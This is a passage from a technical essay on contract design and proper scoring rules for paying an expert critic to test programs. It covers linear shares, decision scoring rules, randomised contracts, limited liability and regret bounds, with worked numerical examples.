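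*Contracts for acquiring information* (2021) restates Carroll's contract as a formula. The expert receives their share minus the lowest share that any allowed decision would give in that state, so the worst allowed decision pays zero. Removing a decision with a very bad outcome raises the lowest share and so reduces what the principal must add. Carroll also suggests allowing random mixtures of decisions. According to the 2021 paper, this would not work in its setting because nobody could verify that a decision had been random.

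*Portfolio Performance and Agency*, by Dybvig, Farnsworth and Carpenter, derives a similar contract for a fund manager whose research takes effort. If he can credibly communicate what he learned, the best contract restricts his choice of portfolio and pays him a fraction of a benchmark plus a bonus proportional to how far he beats it. If he can't, the investor may also have to reward reports of extreme findings, because otherwise the manager might do too little research and claim that he found nothing unusual.

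### When a share is a scoring rule

The share matches the scoring rule in the running example, and this holds more generally. If the truth always comes out, any linear share of the principal's result is a proper scoring rule. Suppose the critic reports a probability and the principal takes the decision that is best at that probability. If the critic reports honestly, the principal takes the decision that is best given the critic's real belief. The critic's pay rises linearly with the principal's result, so no other report can earn the critic more on average.

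Apart from the added term, the critic's expected pay when it is honest is

G(p) = α × max E[u],

where u is the principal's payoff and the maximum is over her possible decisions. The average uses the belief p. Like the curve for the correct-call bonus, this one is convex and straight between its kinks, so the rule is only weakly proper. The kinks lie at the beliefs where the best decision changes.

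A share also gives the critic an incentive of exactly α × v for any investigation, where v is the investigation's value to the principal. Other proper rules can reward an investigation that is worth nothing to her. For example, in the lopsided case from the last section, nine programs in ten are sound and shipping a flawed one costs 400. The principal should ship whenever she is at least 80% sure that the program is sound, so a linear share has its kink at 0.8. The best scoring rule under a cap has its kink at the prior, 0.9.

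Suppose the critic discovers a check that moves its belief from 0.9 to either 0.85 or 0.95, with equal probability. The principal ships either way, so the check is worthless to her. But the scoring rule with a kink at 0.9 and a cap of 50 pays the critic about 1.4 more on average for running it. If the check costs less than that, the critic prefers it to the 80% test. A linear share pays nothing extra for the check. Like the kinked rule, the worst-case rules of Chen and Yu don't separate useful investigations from useless ones, because they maximise the incentive to learn, not the principal's profit.

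But the share is expensive in this case. α has to be 3/14, or about 0.21, to cover the cost of the 80% test. Limited liability then requires an added payment of about 86 for every flawed program, and a critic that runs the test receives about 22 on average, compared with 8 under the scoring rule for the same work. The test is worth only 14, so a principal who could offer only the share would do better to ship untested. If she knows what the critic can do, the scoring rule is the better contract.

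The two schemes coincide only if the principal audits every program, because she must also pay the added term for flawed programs she holds back.

### Drawing the share at random

Carroll's theorem compares single contracts that the principal fixes in advance. *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) shows that the principal can improve her guarantee by choosing between two linear contracts at random and telling the agent which one before he acts.

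In Carroll's example, suppose the principal flips a coin between a share of 1/3 and a share of 0.3. The worst free action the agent would choose yields 60 under a share of 1/3, and only about 56.7 under a share of 0.3 alone. But the agent has the same options whichever contract she draws. If he has a free action that yields 60, he will use it under the smaller share too, so she keeps 40 half the time and 42 the other half, an average of 41. No other set of unknown actions gives her a lower average.

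Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, find the best way to randomise. For Carroll's example, their formula gives a guarantee of about 51, with shares drawn from a continuous range between 0 and roughly 0.43. About a fifth of the time the share is below one ninth, which is too small to make the known action worthwhile for the agent. If he has no unknown actions, the random contract brings the principal about 51 on average, compared with 60 from a fixed share of one third. In other cases the gain from randomising can be arbitrarily large.

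These findings weaken the case for a single fixed share but support linear contracts. Kambhampati and colleagues prove that replacing every contract in a random mixture with a suitable linear one never lowers the guarantee. The agent therefore always faces a linear contract, even though he can't predict its percentage.

Randomising over shares protects the principal if the agent's options are already fixed when she draws the share. If she instead expects the worst possible options for whichever share she draws, randomising doesn't help, and Carroll's original answer still holds. Kambhampati and colleagues think the first assumption is more reasonable when the uncertainty concerns physical facts, such as which agent she has hired or what is technically feasible, because a lottery over contracts can't change those facts.

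### Where debt does better

A different contract can be better when the principal is ignorant of something else. In *Simple Incentives and Diverse Beliefs* (Rosenthal, 2025), the principal knows the agent's possible effort levels and what they cost him, but not his beliefs about how output is distributed. In one example, both sides know that low, medium and high effort produce average outputs of 40, 80 and 120 and cost the agent 0, 5 and 20. Output can't exceed 160. To be sure of high effort with a linear contract, the principal has to pay the agent three eighths of output, which leaves her 75 on average.

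The principal does better with a *debt contract*, which gives her the first 80 of output and the agent everything above it. Whatever the agent believes, he does at least as well from high effort as from low effort. He may choose medium effort, but by her estimates she gets 80 whether he chooses medium or high.

This advantage disappears if output can go as high as 250. An agent might then see low effort as a 16% chance of 250 and an 84% chance of nothing, which still averages 40. Under the debt contract, that gamble is worth 27.2 to him, while he can count on only 20 from high effort. The share of three eighths is now the best contract, and neither menus nor randomising improves on it. Rosenthal proves more generally that linear contracts are best in this model when the range of possible output is wide enough.

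Debt can also beat a linear share when the agent searches through ideas one at a time and uses the best one he finds. Suppose that a known idea is certain to yield 90 and costs 10 to investigate, and that the principal takes the first 80. The agent won't stop before trying the known idea unless he already has something worth at least 80, so she is sure of 80, twice Carroll's guarantee. (As before, an indifferent agent does what she prefers.)

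In Carroll's model the same contract would be dangerous for the principal, because the agent takes only one action. A free action with a 1% chance of yielding 180 would earn the agent 1 on average, compared with 0 from the known action, and leave the principal with 0.8. An agent who searches can try the risky idea and still go back to the known one if it fails.

The results on debt and on randomising are about agents who produce output, so they don't establish which contract is best for an expert whose work only informs a decision.

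### The price of caution

A principal may reasonably doubt that an agent who needs 10 units of effort to produce 90 could also produce 60 with no effort. Carroll replied in 2015 that the theorem doesn't depend on this possibility. If the principal knows a minimum effort for each level of average output, and that minimum is a convex function of output, a linear contract still gives the best guarantee. The result also holds if she allows for at most one action beyond those she knows.

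The principal must, however, allow for many possibilities about what that one action is. If she is confident that any unknown action closely resembles a known one, the theorem no longer applies. The case for giving a critic a larger share therefore depends on whether the critic might have shortcuts quite unlike the test the principal has in mind.

The protection can also leave the principal with less. If the agent in Carroll's example has only the known action, a share of one third leaves her with 60, while a share of one ninth would leave her with 80. Carroll warns against using his theorem to justify the common practice in economics of assuming that the principal knows everything the agent can do and then allowing only linear contracts. The best share in such a model generally differs from the one that gives the best guarantee, and the best contract need not be linear. Keppo and Li, who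 specify the evaluator's options fully, find that a contract with three levels of pay is enough.

Another alternative to planning for the worst case is to assign probabilities to what the principal doesn't know. Wang (2026) does this in *Contracting for Information* for a researcher who alone knows the cost of acquiring information and can privately invest in lowering it. The best contract can then call for complicated investigations, with more possible conclusions than states of the world, and their design can be sensitive to the principal's initial beliefs. A principal who trusts her probabilities may gain from that extra detail, but if she has no basis for them, she would be tailoring the contract to guesses.

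Carroll suggests that people who write contracts may know their description of the job is only approximate, and may settle for a contract that works reasonably well across many similar descriptions rather than literally maximise a worst case. On that reading, the principal in the running example only needs to doubt that she has thought of everything the critic might do. She doesn't need to believe that there is a free skim that is right 65% of the time.

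## Payment when the advice decides what is observed

Suppose the principal stops auditing the programs she holds back, so she finds out whether a program is sound only by shipping it. The critic recommends "ship" or "hold" and forecasts the result of that action. The principal follows the recommendation, sees the result, and pays the critic using a *decision scoring rule*, a formula that depends on the recommendation, the forecast and that result.

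Suppose the quadratic rule from before pays the critic, and let r be the critic's reported probability that the recommended action will earn 100. Let the maximum payment be 33.3, which was enough to get the 80% test run when an auditor checked every program. A held program always earns 0, so a critic that recommends holding can report r = 0, be exactly right, and collect 33.3 every time.

A critic that runs the test and reports honestly earns less. When the program fails, the critic recommends holding and also collects 33.3. When the program passes, the critic recommends shipping with r = 0.8 and averages 28. Its overall average is 30.7, or 27.7 after the cost of the test. So the critic skips the test and recommends holding every program, and the principal pays 33.3 per program for a result of 0. Raising the payment widens the gap. Even a critic that has already seen a program pass would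 rather recommend holding it.

The same problem arises with actions other than holding, because a rule that pays for accuracy favours the action whose outcome is easiest to predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* compares a best action that leads to any of several outcomes with equal probability and a bad action that always leads to the same bad outcome. If the best action has ten possible outcomes, the paper's version of the Brier score pays an honest expert 0.1 on average for recommending it and 1 for recommending the bad action.

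### Trying every action at random

In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*. Traders forecast the outcome of each option, the principal takes the option with the best forecast, and bets on the other options are void. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm pointed out in 2010 that this gives traders a reason to lie.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the problem with a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The market pays traders for improving on the previous forecast, using a quadratic score. If this trader corrects the solar forecast and leaves wind alone, the company chooses wind and the correction earns nothing. If the trader also claims that wind has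 no chance, the company chooses solar, which the trader believes is the worse option, and the correction earns 2/9 on average.

Othman and Sandholm showed that no scoring rule can make honest forecasts for every action strictly best if the principal picks her action by a fixed, non-random rule. This is because when two experts disagree only about an action that the principal won't try, nothing she observes can bear on their disagreement. The same report is then best for both of them, and it can't be the honest report of both.

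Chen and colleagues fix this by having the principal choose at random, with some chance of taking each action, and divide the score by the probability of the action she took. If she had a 5% chance of taking an action and takes it, the score for that action's forecast is multiplied by 20. On average, the expert earns what it would have earned if she had tested every forecast. They compare her to an overworked teaching assistant who grades only one question on each exam. Students will prepare evenly for all the questions only if any question might be chosen and the assistant gives more weight to the less likely ones.

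In the running example, suppose the principal ships every program that the critic calls sound and a random 5% of those it calls flawed. She doesn't need to hold any programs at random, because everyone knows what a held program earns. A correct "sound" call pays 10. A "flawed" call pays 10/0.05 = 200 if she ships the program anyway and it proves flawed, and nothing otherwise. For a risk-neutral critic, this is as good as the old bonus of 10 for every correct call, so the critic runs the test.

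This loses the principal money because she has to ship some flawed programs. Half of all programs fail the test, and she ships 5% of those at an average loss of 60, which costs her 1.5 per program. She could cut this to 0.3 by shipping only 1% of them, but then she would have to pay 1,000 for a correct "flawed" on a program that can earn her at most 100. A risk-averse critic would also put little value on a 1% chance of 1,000. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance arrangement that moves the principal's side of this risk to a risk-neutral third party, but she still has to ship the flawed programs.

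The critic also has reason to doubt that the principal will ship a program it has called flawed, because by then she would rather not. If it expects her to back out, it has no reason to work on its "flawed" verdicts. Chen and colleagues note that she doesn't have to settle the exact probabilities in advance, but the experts must still believe that she will give every action some chance. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that a principal who wants the smallest worst-case regret should always take the best action according to the report.

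### What a recommendation can reveal

A principal who won't randomise can ask for less information. Chen and colleagues suggest that she ask a single expert which action to take and pay the expert a percentage of the profit. The expert then wants the best action too, so she can take the one the expert recommends. Othman and Sandholm had already found rules that elicit slightly more when every action ends in either a good or a bad outcome. Their rules get the expert to name the action most likely to end well and to report its probability honestly, but not the probabilities for the other actions.

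Oesterheld and Conitzer worked out to what extent this is possible when there are more than two outcomes. They call a decision scoring rule proper if an honest recommendation with an honest forecast earns the expert at least as much on average as any other report.

The first step is that an honest expert's average pay can depend only on how much the recommended action is worth to the principal. Suppose a program has passed the test, so that shipping it is worth 60 on average, and a distributor also offers a certain 60 for it. The critic must earn the same from either recommendation. If the rule paid a little more for the certain sale, it would still pay more when the distributor offered only 59.9, and the critic would recommend the sale although shipping was better. (This relies on average pay having no sudden jumps, which Oesterheld and Conitzer derive from its convexity.)

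This step already rules out the bonus for correct calls. Under a proper decision scoring rule, the critic earns 0 for a held program however sure it is that the program is flawed, but the bonus paid the critic more on average the surer it was.

The second step is that the expert loses nothing by misdescribing the odds, as long as it gets the average right. Suppose the critic expects a certain 60 from a sale but reports that the result is equally likely to come from the sale or from shipping, which has an 80% chance of +100 and a 20% chance of −100. The reported average is still 60. If this report were true, the critic's expected pay would be the average of what the report earns when the sale is certain and what it earns when the program is shipped. Neither amount can be more than an honest report would earn in that case. By the first step, all honest reports with an average of 60 earn the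 same, and this report would be one of them if it were true, so both amounts must equal what those reports earn. The false report therefore earns as much as the honest one.

The principal therefore can't give the expert a strict incentive to reveal the variance of the result or the chance of a disaster. She can still ask, and the expert has no reason to lie, but it also has no reason to find out the answer. This doesn't matter when shipping has only two possible results, because an average of 60 can then only mean a probability of 0.8. It matters when there are three or more, because different probabilities can then give the same average.

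The restriction applies only to outcomes that depend on her decision. For example, if she scans the program herself before deciding, she can use the ordinary quadratic rule to pay the critic for predicting the result.

The third step is that the critic's pay must be a straight-line function of the principal's result. Hold the reported average fixed at 60. A certain 60 and the 80/20 gamble must bring the same average pay, so the payment for a result of 60 has to lie on the line between the payments for −100 and +100. Other gambles pin down the payments for other results in the same way. The line can't slope downwards, or the critic would gain by recommending a worse action. With y for the principal's result, this leaves

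pay = q × y − T,

where q is zero or more, and both q and T may depend on the average that the critic reports. Oesterheld and Conitzer read this as a sale of shares: the expert buys q shares in the principal's project for a total price of T. Since q can't be negative, nobody can bet against the project, which has consequences when several experts advise on the same decision.

### A price list for shares

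In the running example, each share pays the critic 1% of the principal's result, including losses. The critic starts with ten free shares and can buy up to ten more when it makes its recommendation. The first extra share costs 0.05, and each one after that costs 0.10 more than the last. The critic keeps buying as long as the next share is worth more to it than its price.

| Result the critic expects | Value of a share | Extra shares bought |
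|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 3 |
| 60 | 0.60 | 6 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 9 |

If the critic buys six shares, the principal can infer that it expects a result between 55 and 65. A finer list would narrow this range.

After a pass, the critic pays 1.8 for six shares worth 3.6, and its free shares are worth 6, so it expects a net 7.8. After a fail, it recommends holding, buys no shares and gets nothing. The two outcomes average 3.9, which is enough to cover the cost of the test. A critic that skips the test expects 0, whatever it recommends.

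The free shares are needed because a critic that holds no shares has no stake in what the principal does. The prices must also be the same for every recommendation. If shares in a shipped program were cheaper than shares in one that was held back, the critic would have a reason to recommend shipping that had nothing to do with the program.

If the steps in the price list become arbitrarily small and the list has no upper end, the extra shares of a critic that reports an expected result of m̂ pay

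(m̂ × y − ½m̂²) / 1000.

If the critic expects a result of m but reports m̂, and neither is negative, its payment averages [m² − (m̂ − m)²] / 2000. As under the quadratic rule, the critic loses in proportion to the square of its misreport, so it does best only by reporting honestly. But it now forecasts the principal's result from the recommended action, and the m² term gives it a reason to make that result large.

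Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from some edge cases, every proper decision scoring rule corresponds to a price list of this kind, perhaps with a fixed fee on top. Equivalently, the critic's expected pay must be a convex, non-decreasing function of the result it expects. The slope at each point is the number of shares the critic holds there. With a linear share, the slope is constant, so the critic has no additional shares to buy.

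The price list violates limited liability. If the principal ships a program that proves flawed, the critic's sixteen shares lose 16, on top of the 1.8 it paid for six of them. The principal could protect the critic with a fixed fee, but she would have to pay it on every program because she can't tell which held programs were flawed. This is one reason unseen outcomes make advice expensive.

### Paying for useless information

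A price list tells the principal more than a linear share does, but it can send the critic after the wrong information. Suppose everybody knows that a program is sound, and shipping it will earn 80 if demand is strong and 20 if demand is weak, with equal probability. The principal will ship it either way. The critic has time for only one of two investigations, which cost it the same:

- A demand study would show whether demand is strong or weak. Because the principal ships anyway, it is worth nothing to her.
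- A comparison of two release dates would show which is better. It raises her average result from 50 to 51, so it is worth 1.

With ten free shares and the smooth price list, the critic gains 0.45 from the demand study and only 0.15 from the comparison. It buys more shares if it learns that demand is strong, because the extra shares are then worth more than their listed prices, and fewer if it learns that demand is weak. If it had the ten free shares but could not buy more, it would gain 0 from the study and 0.1 from the comparison.

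Oesterheld and Conitzer report that only linear rules elicit the best recommendation without ever making the expert prefer irrelevant information to relevant information. The example shows why other rules fail. As with ordinary scoring rules, any bend in the curve of expected pay rewards the critic for some news that wouldn't change the principal's decision. The critic then gains more from that news than from some other investigation that would improve the decision slightly. A linear share avoids this because it has no bend.

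I think this is a strong argument for linear shares only if the principal has little use for the forecast. A firm that must plan its cash flow might reasonably accept some distortion to get a forecast, and it can keep the distortion small. If the principal sells a hundredth as many extra shares at the same prices, the critic gains only 0.0045 from the demand study and just over 0.1 from the comparison. The critic would still choose the wrong investigation in some cases, but only where the right one was worth very little.

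### Overruled advice and imperfect measures

These results assume that the principal always follows the advice. She can still use her own information if she can say in advance what she might see. Oesterheld and Conitzer then have the expert recommend an action for each possible observation, for example "ship unless your scan finds a leak".

The critic's incentive weakens if the principal overrules it for reasons unrelated to the programs' quality. If she holds back a quarter of the programs the critic recommends shipping, a tenth of the result gives the critic only 2.25 for running the test instead of 3. She would have to raise its share to about 13.3% to restore the original 3.

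Suppose instead that she overrules the critic skilfully, and her own check catches half of the flawed programs it recommends. The critic can then recommend everything untested and rely on her to catch some of the mistakes. With a share of a tenth, its incentive to test falls to 1. But the test is also worth only 10 to her instead of 30, so the share still reflects what the critic's work adds.

The principal must also be able to measure what she cares about, because the critic will pursue whatever determines the value of its shares. Oesterheld and Conitzer warn that an expert whose pay rises exponentially with the principal's utility would sometimes favour a risky action over a safe one with higher average utility. A principal who dislikes risk has to pay in proportion to her utility, not her money. Chen and colleagues find that some payment rule can elicit the best recommendation for a wide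 class of preferences, but no rule can do so for a principal who would rather toss a coin between two actions than take either.

The result often arrives too late to base pay on it. In Xia's model of partially contractible states, pay depends instead on early evidence such as sales figures. In the running example, suppose the principal can survey trial users of every program, including those she holds, and the survey gives the right answer 75% of the time. She pays the critic 20 whenever its call agrees with the survey. A critic that guesses agrees half the time and averages 10, while one that runs the test agrees 65% of the time and averages 13. The extra 3 just covers the cost of the test.

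So a noisy survey can replace the audit, but the bonus has to double from 10 to 20. If the survey is right with probability s, the required bonus is 10/(2s − 1), which is 50 when s is 60% and grows without limit as s falls toward one half.

The survey must also distinguish the states that matter for the decision. If some flawed programs crash and others leak data, and trial users notice only the crashes, a leaking program looks just like a sound one in the survey. The critic would then earn more by calling it sound. Early sales figures have the further drawback that they exist only for products the firm has launched, so a firm that relies on them still learns nothing about the projects it turned down.

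### An expert with a stake in the decision

The characterisation also assumes that the expert cares only about the pay, not about what the principal does. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, drops this assumption. In his example, a mayor asks the local weather forecaster about the chance of rain, and will hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall depending on the answer. The forecaster is related to the owner of the hall. Everyone will see whether it rains, wherever the ceremony takes place, so the mayor can use an ordinary scoring rule. But the forecaster may accept a lower score to get the booking for the hall.

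Boutilier's solution is a *compensation rule*. The principal works out what the expert gains from each decision and chooses payments so that the payment and that gain together form a proper scoring rule. If the expert can verify the principal's decision afterwards, it doesn't need to know in advance how she will decide.

A private stake in shipping can stop a critic from running a test even when the stake is too small to make it lie about the result. Suppose an auditor again checks every program and a correct call pays 10, but the critic privately gains 4 whenever the principal ships. If the critic has seen a program fail the test, it still reports honestly, because "hold" earns 8 on average and "ship" earns 2 plus the private 4. But it earns more by skipping the test. Recommending "ship" for every program without testing earns 5 + 4 = 9, while running the test and reporting honestly earns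 8 from the bonus and 2 from the programs that ship, minus 3 for the test, for a total of 7.

The principal can cancel the critic's stake by paying an extra 4 for every program she holds. The critic then gains 4 whichever way the principal decides, and the test is once again worth running. She can also add the 4 to a linear share when there is no auditor, because she always knows what she decided.

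To do so, she has to know the size of the stake. If the stake is really 5 and she pays 4, the critic goes back to recommending everything untested, unless she also raises the bonus to about 11.7. Boutilier derives limits on how much an expert can gain by misreporting when the principal only roughly knows the expert's interests, and on how much the principal can lose as a result. The limits are tighter when the curve of the expert's total expected gain bends more sharply. The bend matters most near the beliefs at which the principal's decision changes, since elsewhere a slightly distorted forecast leads her to the same decision.

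## Where overpayment comes from and how large it is

If the principal could watch the critic run the 80% test, she would reimburse its cost of 3 and keep 27. Under all the contracts below, the critic runs the same test unwatched, but the average payment ranges from 3 to 28.

| What the principal learns | Can pay be negative? | Contract | Average pay without the test | Average pay with the test | Rent |
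|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | Yes | 5 for a right call, −5 for a wrong one | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| The truth | No | 10 for a right call (the V-shaped rule) | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| The truth | No | Quadratic rule, reports limited to 0.2–0.8, every payment cut by 12 | 13 | 16 | 13 |
| The truth | No | Quadratic rule | 25 | 28 | 25 |
| The result of her decision | Yes | A tenth of the result | 0 | 3 | 0 |
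| The result of her decision | No | 20 for shipping a sound program, 0 for shipping a flawed one, 10 for holding | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| The result of her decision | Yes | Half of the result | 0 | 15 | 12 |

With the test, the critic's calls are right 80% of the time, so a contract that pays 5 for a right call and deducts 5 for a wrong one pays 3 on average, and a bonus of 10 for a right call averages 8. A quadratic rule with a maximum of 33.3 pays an honest critic 32 for a right call and 12 for a wrong one, an average of 28. If the principal bars reports outside 0.2–0.8, no payment is below 12, so she can subtract 12 from every payment and pay 16 on average. Under the sixth contract, the critic earns an average of 16 on programs that pass the test and 10 on programs that fail, which averages 13. The average result is 30, so a one-tenth share pays 3 on average and a one-half share pays 15.

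In every row but the last, running the test adds 3 to the critic's pay, which just covers the cost of the test, so the critic's rent is whatever it would have earned by doing nothing. Under the half share, an idle critic earns nothing, but running the test adds 15 to its pay when 3 would have been enough. The principal pays an idle critic because of limited liability and, in the sixth row, also because some outcomes go unseen. The half share overpays for work because the principal doesn't know what the work costs.

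### Paying for lucky guesses

A critic that guesses is right half the time, so a bonus of 10 for each correct answer pays it an average of 5 for nothing. The principal can't recover that 5 without charging the critic for wrong answers.

No other contract does better if the truth comes out and pay can't be negative. Suppose a contract pays an idle critic A on average. After a pass, the critic chooses a pair of payments, one for a sound program and one for a flawed one. An idle critic could have chosen the same pair, so at even odds the pair is worth at most A. Since neither payment is negative, the payment for a sound program is at most 2A. A critic who is 80% sure the program is sound therefore expects at most 1.6A from the pair, and the same limit holds after a fail. The test can add at most 0.6A to the critic's pay, so A must be at least 5 to cover a cost of 3.

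Papireddygari and Waggoner (2022), in *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules*, prove this for any number of states. They first show that any menu of contracts amounts to a proper scoring rule, because the evaluator's choice from the menu reveals its belief. The cheapest menu has one ticket for each state, which pays only if that state occurs. The principal sets the prizes so that every ticket is worth the same to someone who hasn't investigated.

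When nine in ten programs are sound, these tickets are the V-shaped rule with a cap of 50, and the rent is 5, the same as at even odds. To set these prizes, the principal needs to know the prior, but the only details of the test she needs are its cost and how much it raises the value of the best ticket.

Less reliable tests bring larger rents. A test that costs 3 and is right 60% of the time needs a bonus of 30, which pays the critic 18 on average. The test is worth only 10 to the principal, so she does without it. She then pays no rent, but because of limited liability she loses the 7 that the first-best would have brought.

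Rents are small when a guess is unlikely to be right. Suppose the principal knows that a program has a fault in one of ten modules, each equally likely, and a test that costs 3 names the right module 80% of the time. A bonus of about 4.29 for naming the right module is enough to make testing as profitable as guessing. A guess earns 0.43 on average and the test earns 3.43 before its cost, so the rent falls from 5 to 0.43. A principal who can choose her question should therefore prefer one that is hard to guess, if the answer is just as useful to her.

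Shao and Fang (2025), in *Incentivizing Truth Exploration and Honest Reporting*, derive a similar contract in a model with several levels of effort. An investigation either uncovers the truth or finds nothing, and more effort makes success more likely. The principal knows the prior, the success rates and the costs. If she learns the truth afterwards, her best contract pays only when the report matches it.

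### Paying for every "hold"

When the principal learns only the result of her decision, she has to pay the same for a mistaken "hold" as for a correct one. Let a be the payment for shipping a sound program and h the payment for holding, with nothing for shipping a flawed program. A critic that runs the test nets 0.4a + 0.5h − 3. If it recommends shipping everything untested, it earns 0.5a, and if it recommends holding everything, it earns h. The test is its best choice only if

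0.5h ≥ 0.1a + 3 and 0.5h ≤ 0.4a − 3.

Both conditions can hold only if a is at least 20. With a = 20, h has to be 10, and the critic's average pay is 13. (Paying something for shipped flawed programs would only raise the bill.)

This contract is the tenth share plus a fixed fee of 10 per program. The fee keeps the critic from owing money when a flawed program ships, and it makes up all of the rent. If the critic could bear losses, the principal could drop the fee and pay 3. In this example, unseen outcomes alone therefore cost her nothing, because a share of the right size works even when outcomes are unseen. They add 5 to what she pays only because she must also protect the critic from losses.

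She can sometimes reduce the overpayment by spending money elsewhere. If she ships a random 5% of the programs that the critic calls flawed, as in the last section, she pays the critic 8 on average and loses 1.5 on the extra flawed programs, for a total of 9.5 instead of 13. A survey of trial users that is right 90% of the time would lower the critic's average pay to 9.25. If the survey is right only 75% of the time, the critic still earns 13, so the survey would gain her nothing.

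When the principal sees only a noisy result of acting on the report, a contract that makes the agent report honestly can cost more than one that doesn't. Shao and Fang give an example with four equally likely states and an investigation that costs 1. Mistaking the first state for the second does the principal no harm, but the agent will report both honestly only if they carry equal expected pay. The cheapest honest contract costs about 1.67. A slightly different contract, under which the agent reports the second state when it has found the first, costs about 1.59. Xia found no such extra cost with a contract that pays on evidence that doesn't depend on the report. Shao and Fang show that honest contracts are again the best ones when every false report would do the principal enough damage.

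### The half share

All these calculations use the cost of the test. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask what a principal should do if she doesn't know the information structure and sees only the result of her decision. They allow negative pay and measure the result relative to what her best uninformed decision would bring, which is 0 in the running example.

For a single expert, they propose paying half of the result. Her regret is then never more than v/2, where v is the value of the information she would acquire in the first-best. No other contract guarantees this.

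With a half share, the principal falls at most v/2 short of the first-best, by Carroll's argument about one known action. The expert can net v/2 − c by acquiring the first-best information, which is worth v and costs c, so the expert's payment must be at least v/2 − c. The principal keeps as much as she pays, so she also gets at least v/2 − c. The first-best is v − c, which is v/2 more.

Two cases show why she can't do better. In the running example, v is 30.

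- The test is free. The first-best is 30, the critic runs the test and takes 15, and the principal's regret is 15.
- The test costs just over 15. Half of 30 doesn't cover the cost, so the critic does nothing. The first-best is just under 15, and the principal loses all of it.

A larger share would cost her more in the first case, but with a smaller one critics would skip more worthwhile tests. With a share of 40%, for example, a critic would refuse a test that costs just over 12, and she would lose nearly 18.

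The same dilemma applies to contracts of any other form. The principal can't observe the cost, so the critic's average pay for information worth 30 is the same whether the information is free or expensive. If that pay is above 15, the principal's regret exceeds 15 when the information is free. If it is below 15, the critic won't acquire the information at a cost slightly under 15, and the principal's regret again exceeds 15. To keep regret from exceeding 15, the average pay must therefore be exactly 15 for every kind of information worth 30. For example, it must be the same for an investigation that finds a project worth 60 half the time and one that finds a project worth 300 a tenth of the time. Only a payment that rises in a straight line with the result meets this condition for every such investigation.

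Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this holds even if the principal knows v. They also point out that not knowing the cost is enough to produce a worst-case regret of v/2, while not knowing what the expert can learn makes the linear share the only contract that achieves it. If the principal knows that the 80% test is the only one available, and she learns the truth afterwards, she can instead pay 25 for a right call and charge 25 for a wrong one. The critic's average pay is still 15.

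At the test's actual cost of 3, the half share gives a regret of 12. The remaining 3 protects against shortcuts the principal doesn't know about. If the critic also had a free shortcut worth slightly more than 24 to the principal, the critic would choose it, and the principal would keep about 12 and have a regret of 15.

### What a little knowledge saves

A half share pays the critic more than necessary if the principal knows that information costs little relative to its value. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a result by Sylvain Chassang in which the principal knows a limit on the ratio of cost to value and uses it to choose a smaller share. With a share α, the principal is guaranteed (1 − α)(v − c/α), which is Carroll's formula with v as the value of information instead of output and c as its cost. If v = 30 and c = 3, the best share is about 32%, which guarantees the principal 14.0, compared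 with 12 under a half share. If the critic has only the test, the smaller share leaves the principal with 20.5 instead of 15.

The principal can reduce her regret further if she can assign probabilities to the critic's costs. Suppose she knows that the test is the critic's only option and thinks its cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Paying the critic a one-third share always covers the cost and leaves her with 20. The average first-best is 25, so her average regret is 5, compared with 10 under a half share. Oesterheld and Conitzer leave open how much a principal with such beliefs could gain in general.

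They measure the loss as a difference because no contract in their setting can guarantee the principal a fixed fraction of the first-best. If information is worth 30 and costs 29.9, she must pay nearly all of the 30 to get it. If it costs 0.1, the same payment would leave her with almost none of the first-best.

The principal can guarantee herself a fraction of the first-best surplus when the agent can vary effort in small steps. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) reviews work by Leonid Hurwicz and Leonard Shapiro, who judged contracts by their ratio to the first-best. They found that linear sharing is optimal when the cost of effort is quadratic and the principal doesn't know one of its parameters. Suppose that producing an output of e costs e²/(2k), where k is the unknown parameter. The first-best output is k, which yields a surplus of k/2. An agent with a share α produces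 αk, so the principal keeps α(1 − α)k. The best share is again one half, which leaves her k/4, or half of the first-best, for every k. This guarantee is possible because the agent always finds some effort worthwhile, whereas the critic either runs the test or doesn't.

The half share requires the critic to bear losses, as Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge. They note that this matters less if the principal can always walk away with nothing lost, because an expert that has seen bad news then doesn't expect a loss and has no reason to withdraw. The principal in the running example has that option, since she can always hold. But a critic with a half share still owes 50 when a shipped program proves flawed. To protect it from that loss, she would have to add a fee of 50 for every program, and would pay 65 on average for a test worth 30. Even if she audited every program and paid the 50 only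 for flawed ones, she would pay 40 on average. So the theorem is of little use to a principal whose evaluator can't pay for its mistakes, unless the possible losses are small compared with the gains.

### Several experts

The guarantee gets worse as the number of experts grows. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the experts know one another's options and costs, and that the principal pays them based on their joint report without being able to tell who contributed what.

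If the information is free, her regret is the sum of all the shares. If only one expert can learn anything useful, and investigating costs just over that expert's share of the value, nobody investigates and her regret is the value minus that share. To balance the two losses, she gives each of n experts 1/(n + 1) of the result and keeps the same fraction herself. Her worst-case regret is then nv/(n + 1), where v is the value. With v = 30, that is 20 for two experts, 22.5 for three and 27 for nine.

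These figures assume that the experts settle on an equilibrium (a set of choices from which none gains by departing alone) that is good for the principal. Suppose two critics each get a third of the result, and each can find half of the evidence at a cost of 3. Both halves together are worth 30, and one half alone is worth nothing. If both critics work, each nets 7. But if each expects the other to idle, neither gains by working, so both idle and the principal loses the full 24 that the first-best would bring. No contract can guarantee her much protection against this kind of failure.

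Much of the expense comes from paying people who may have nothing to contribute. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore consider a principal who has chosen experts who can all learn the same things at the same cost and can each carry out only one investigation. They also assume that leaving out one expert's findings either makes the rest worthless or changes nothing. This would be roughly true of a firm that is not allowed to start a project until it has completed every required check.

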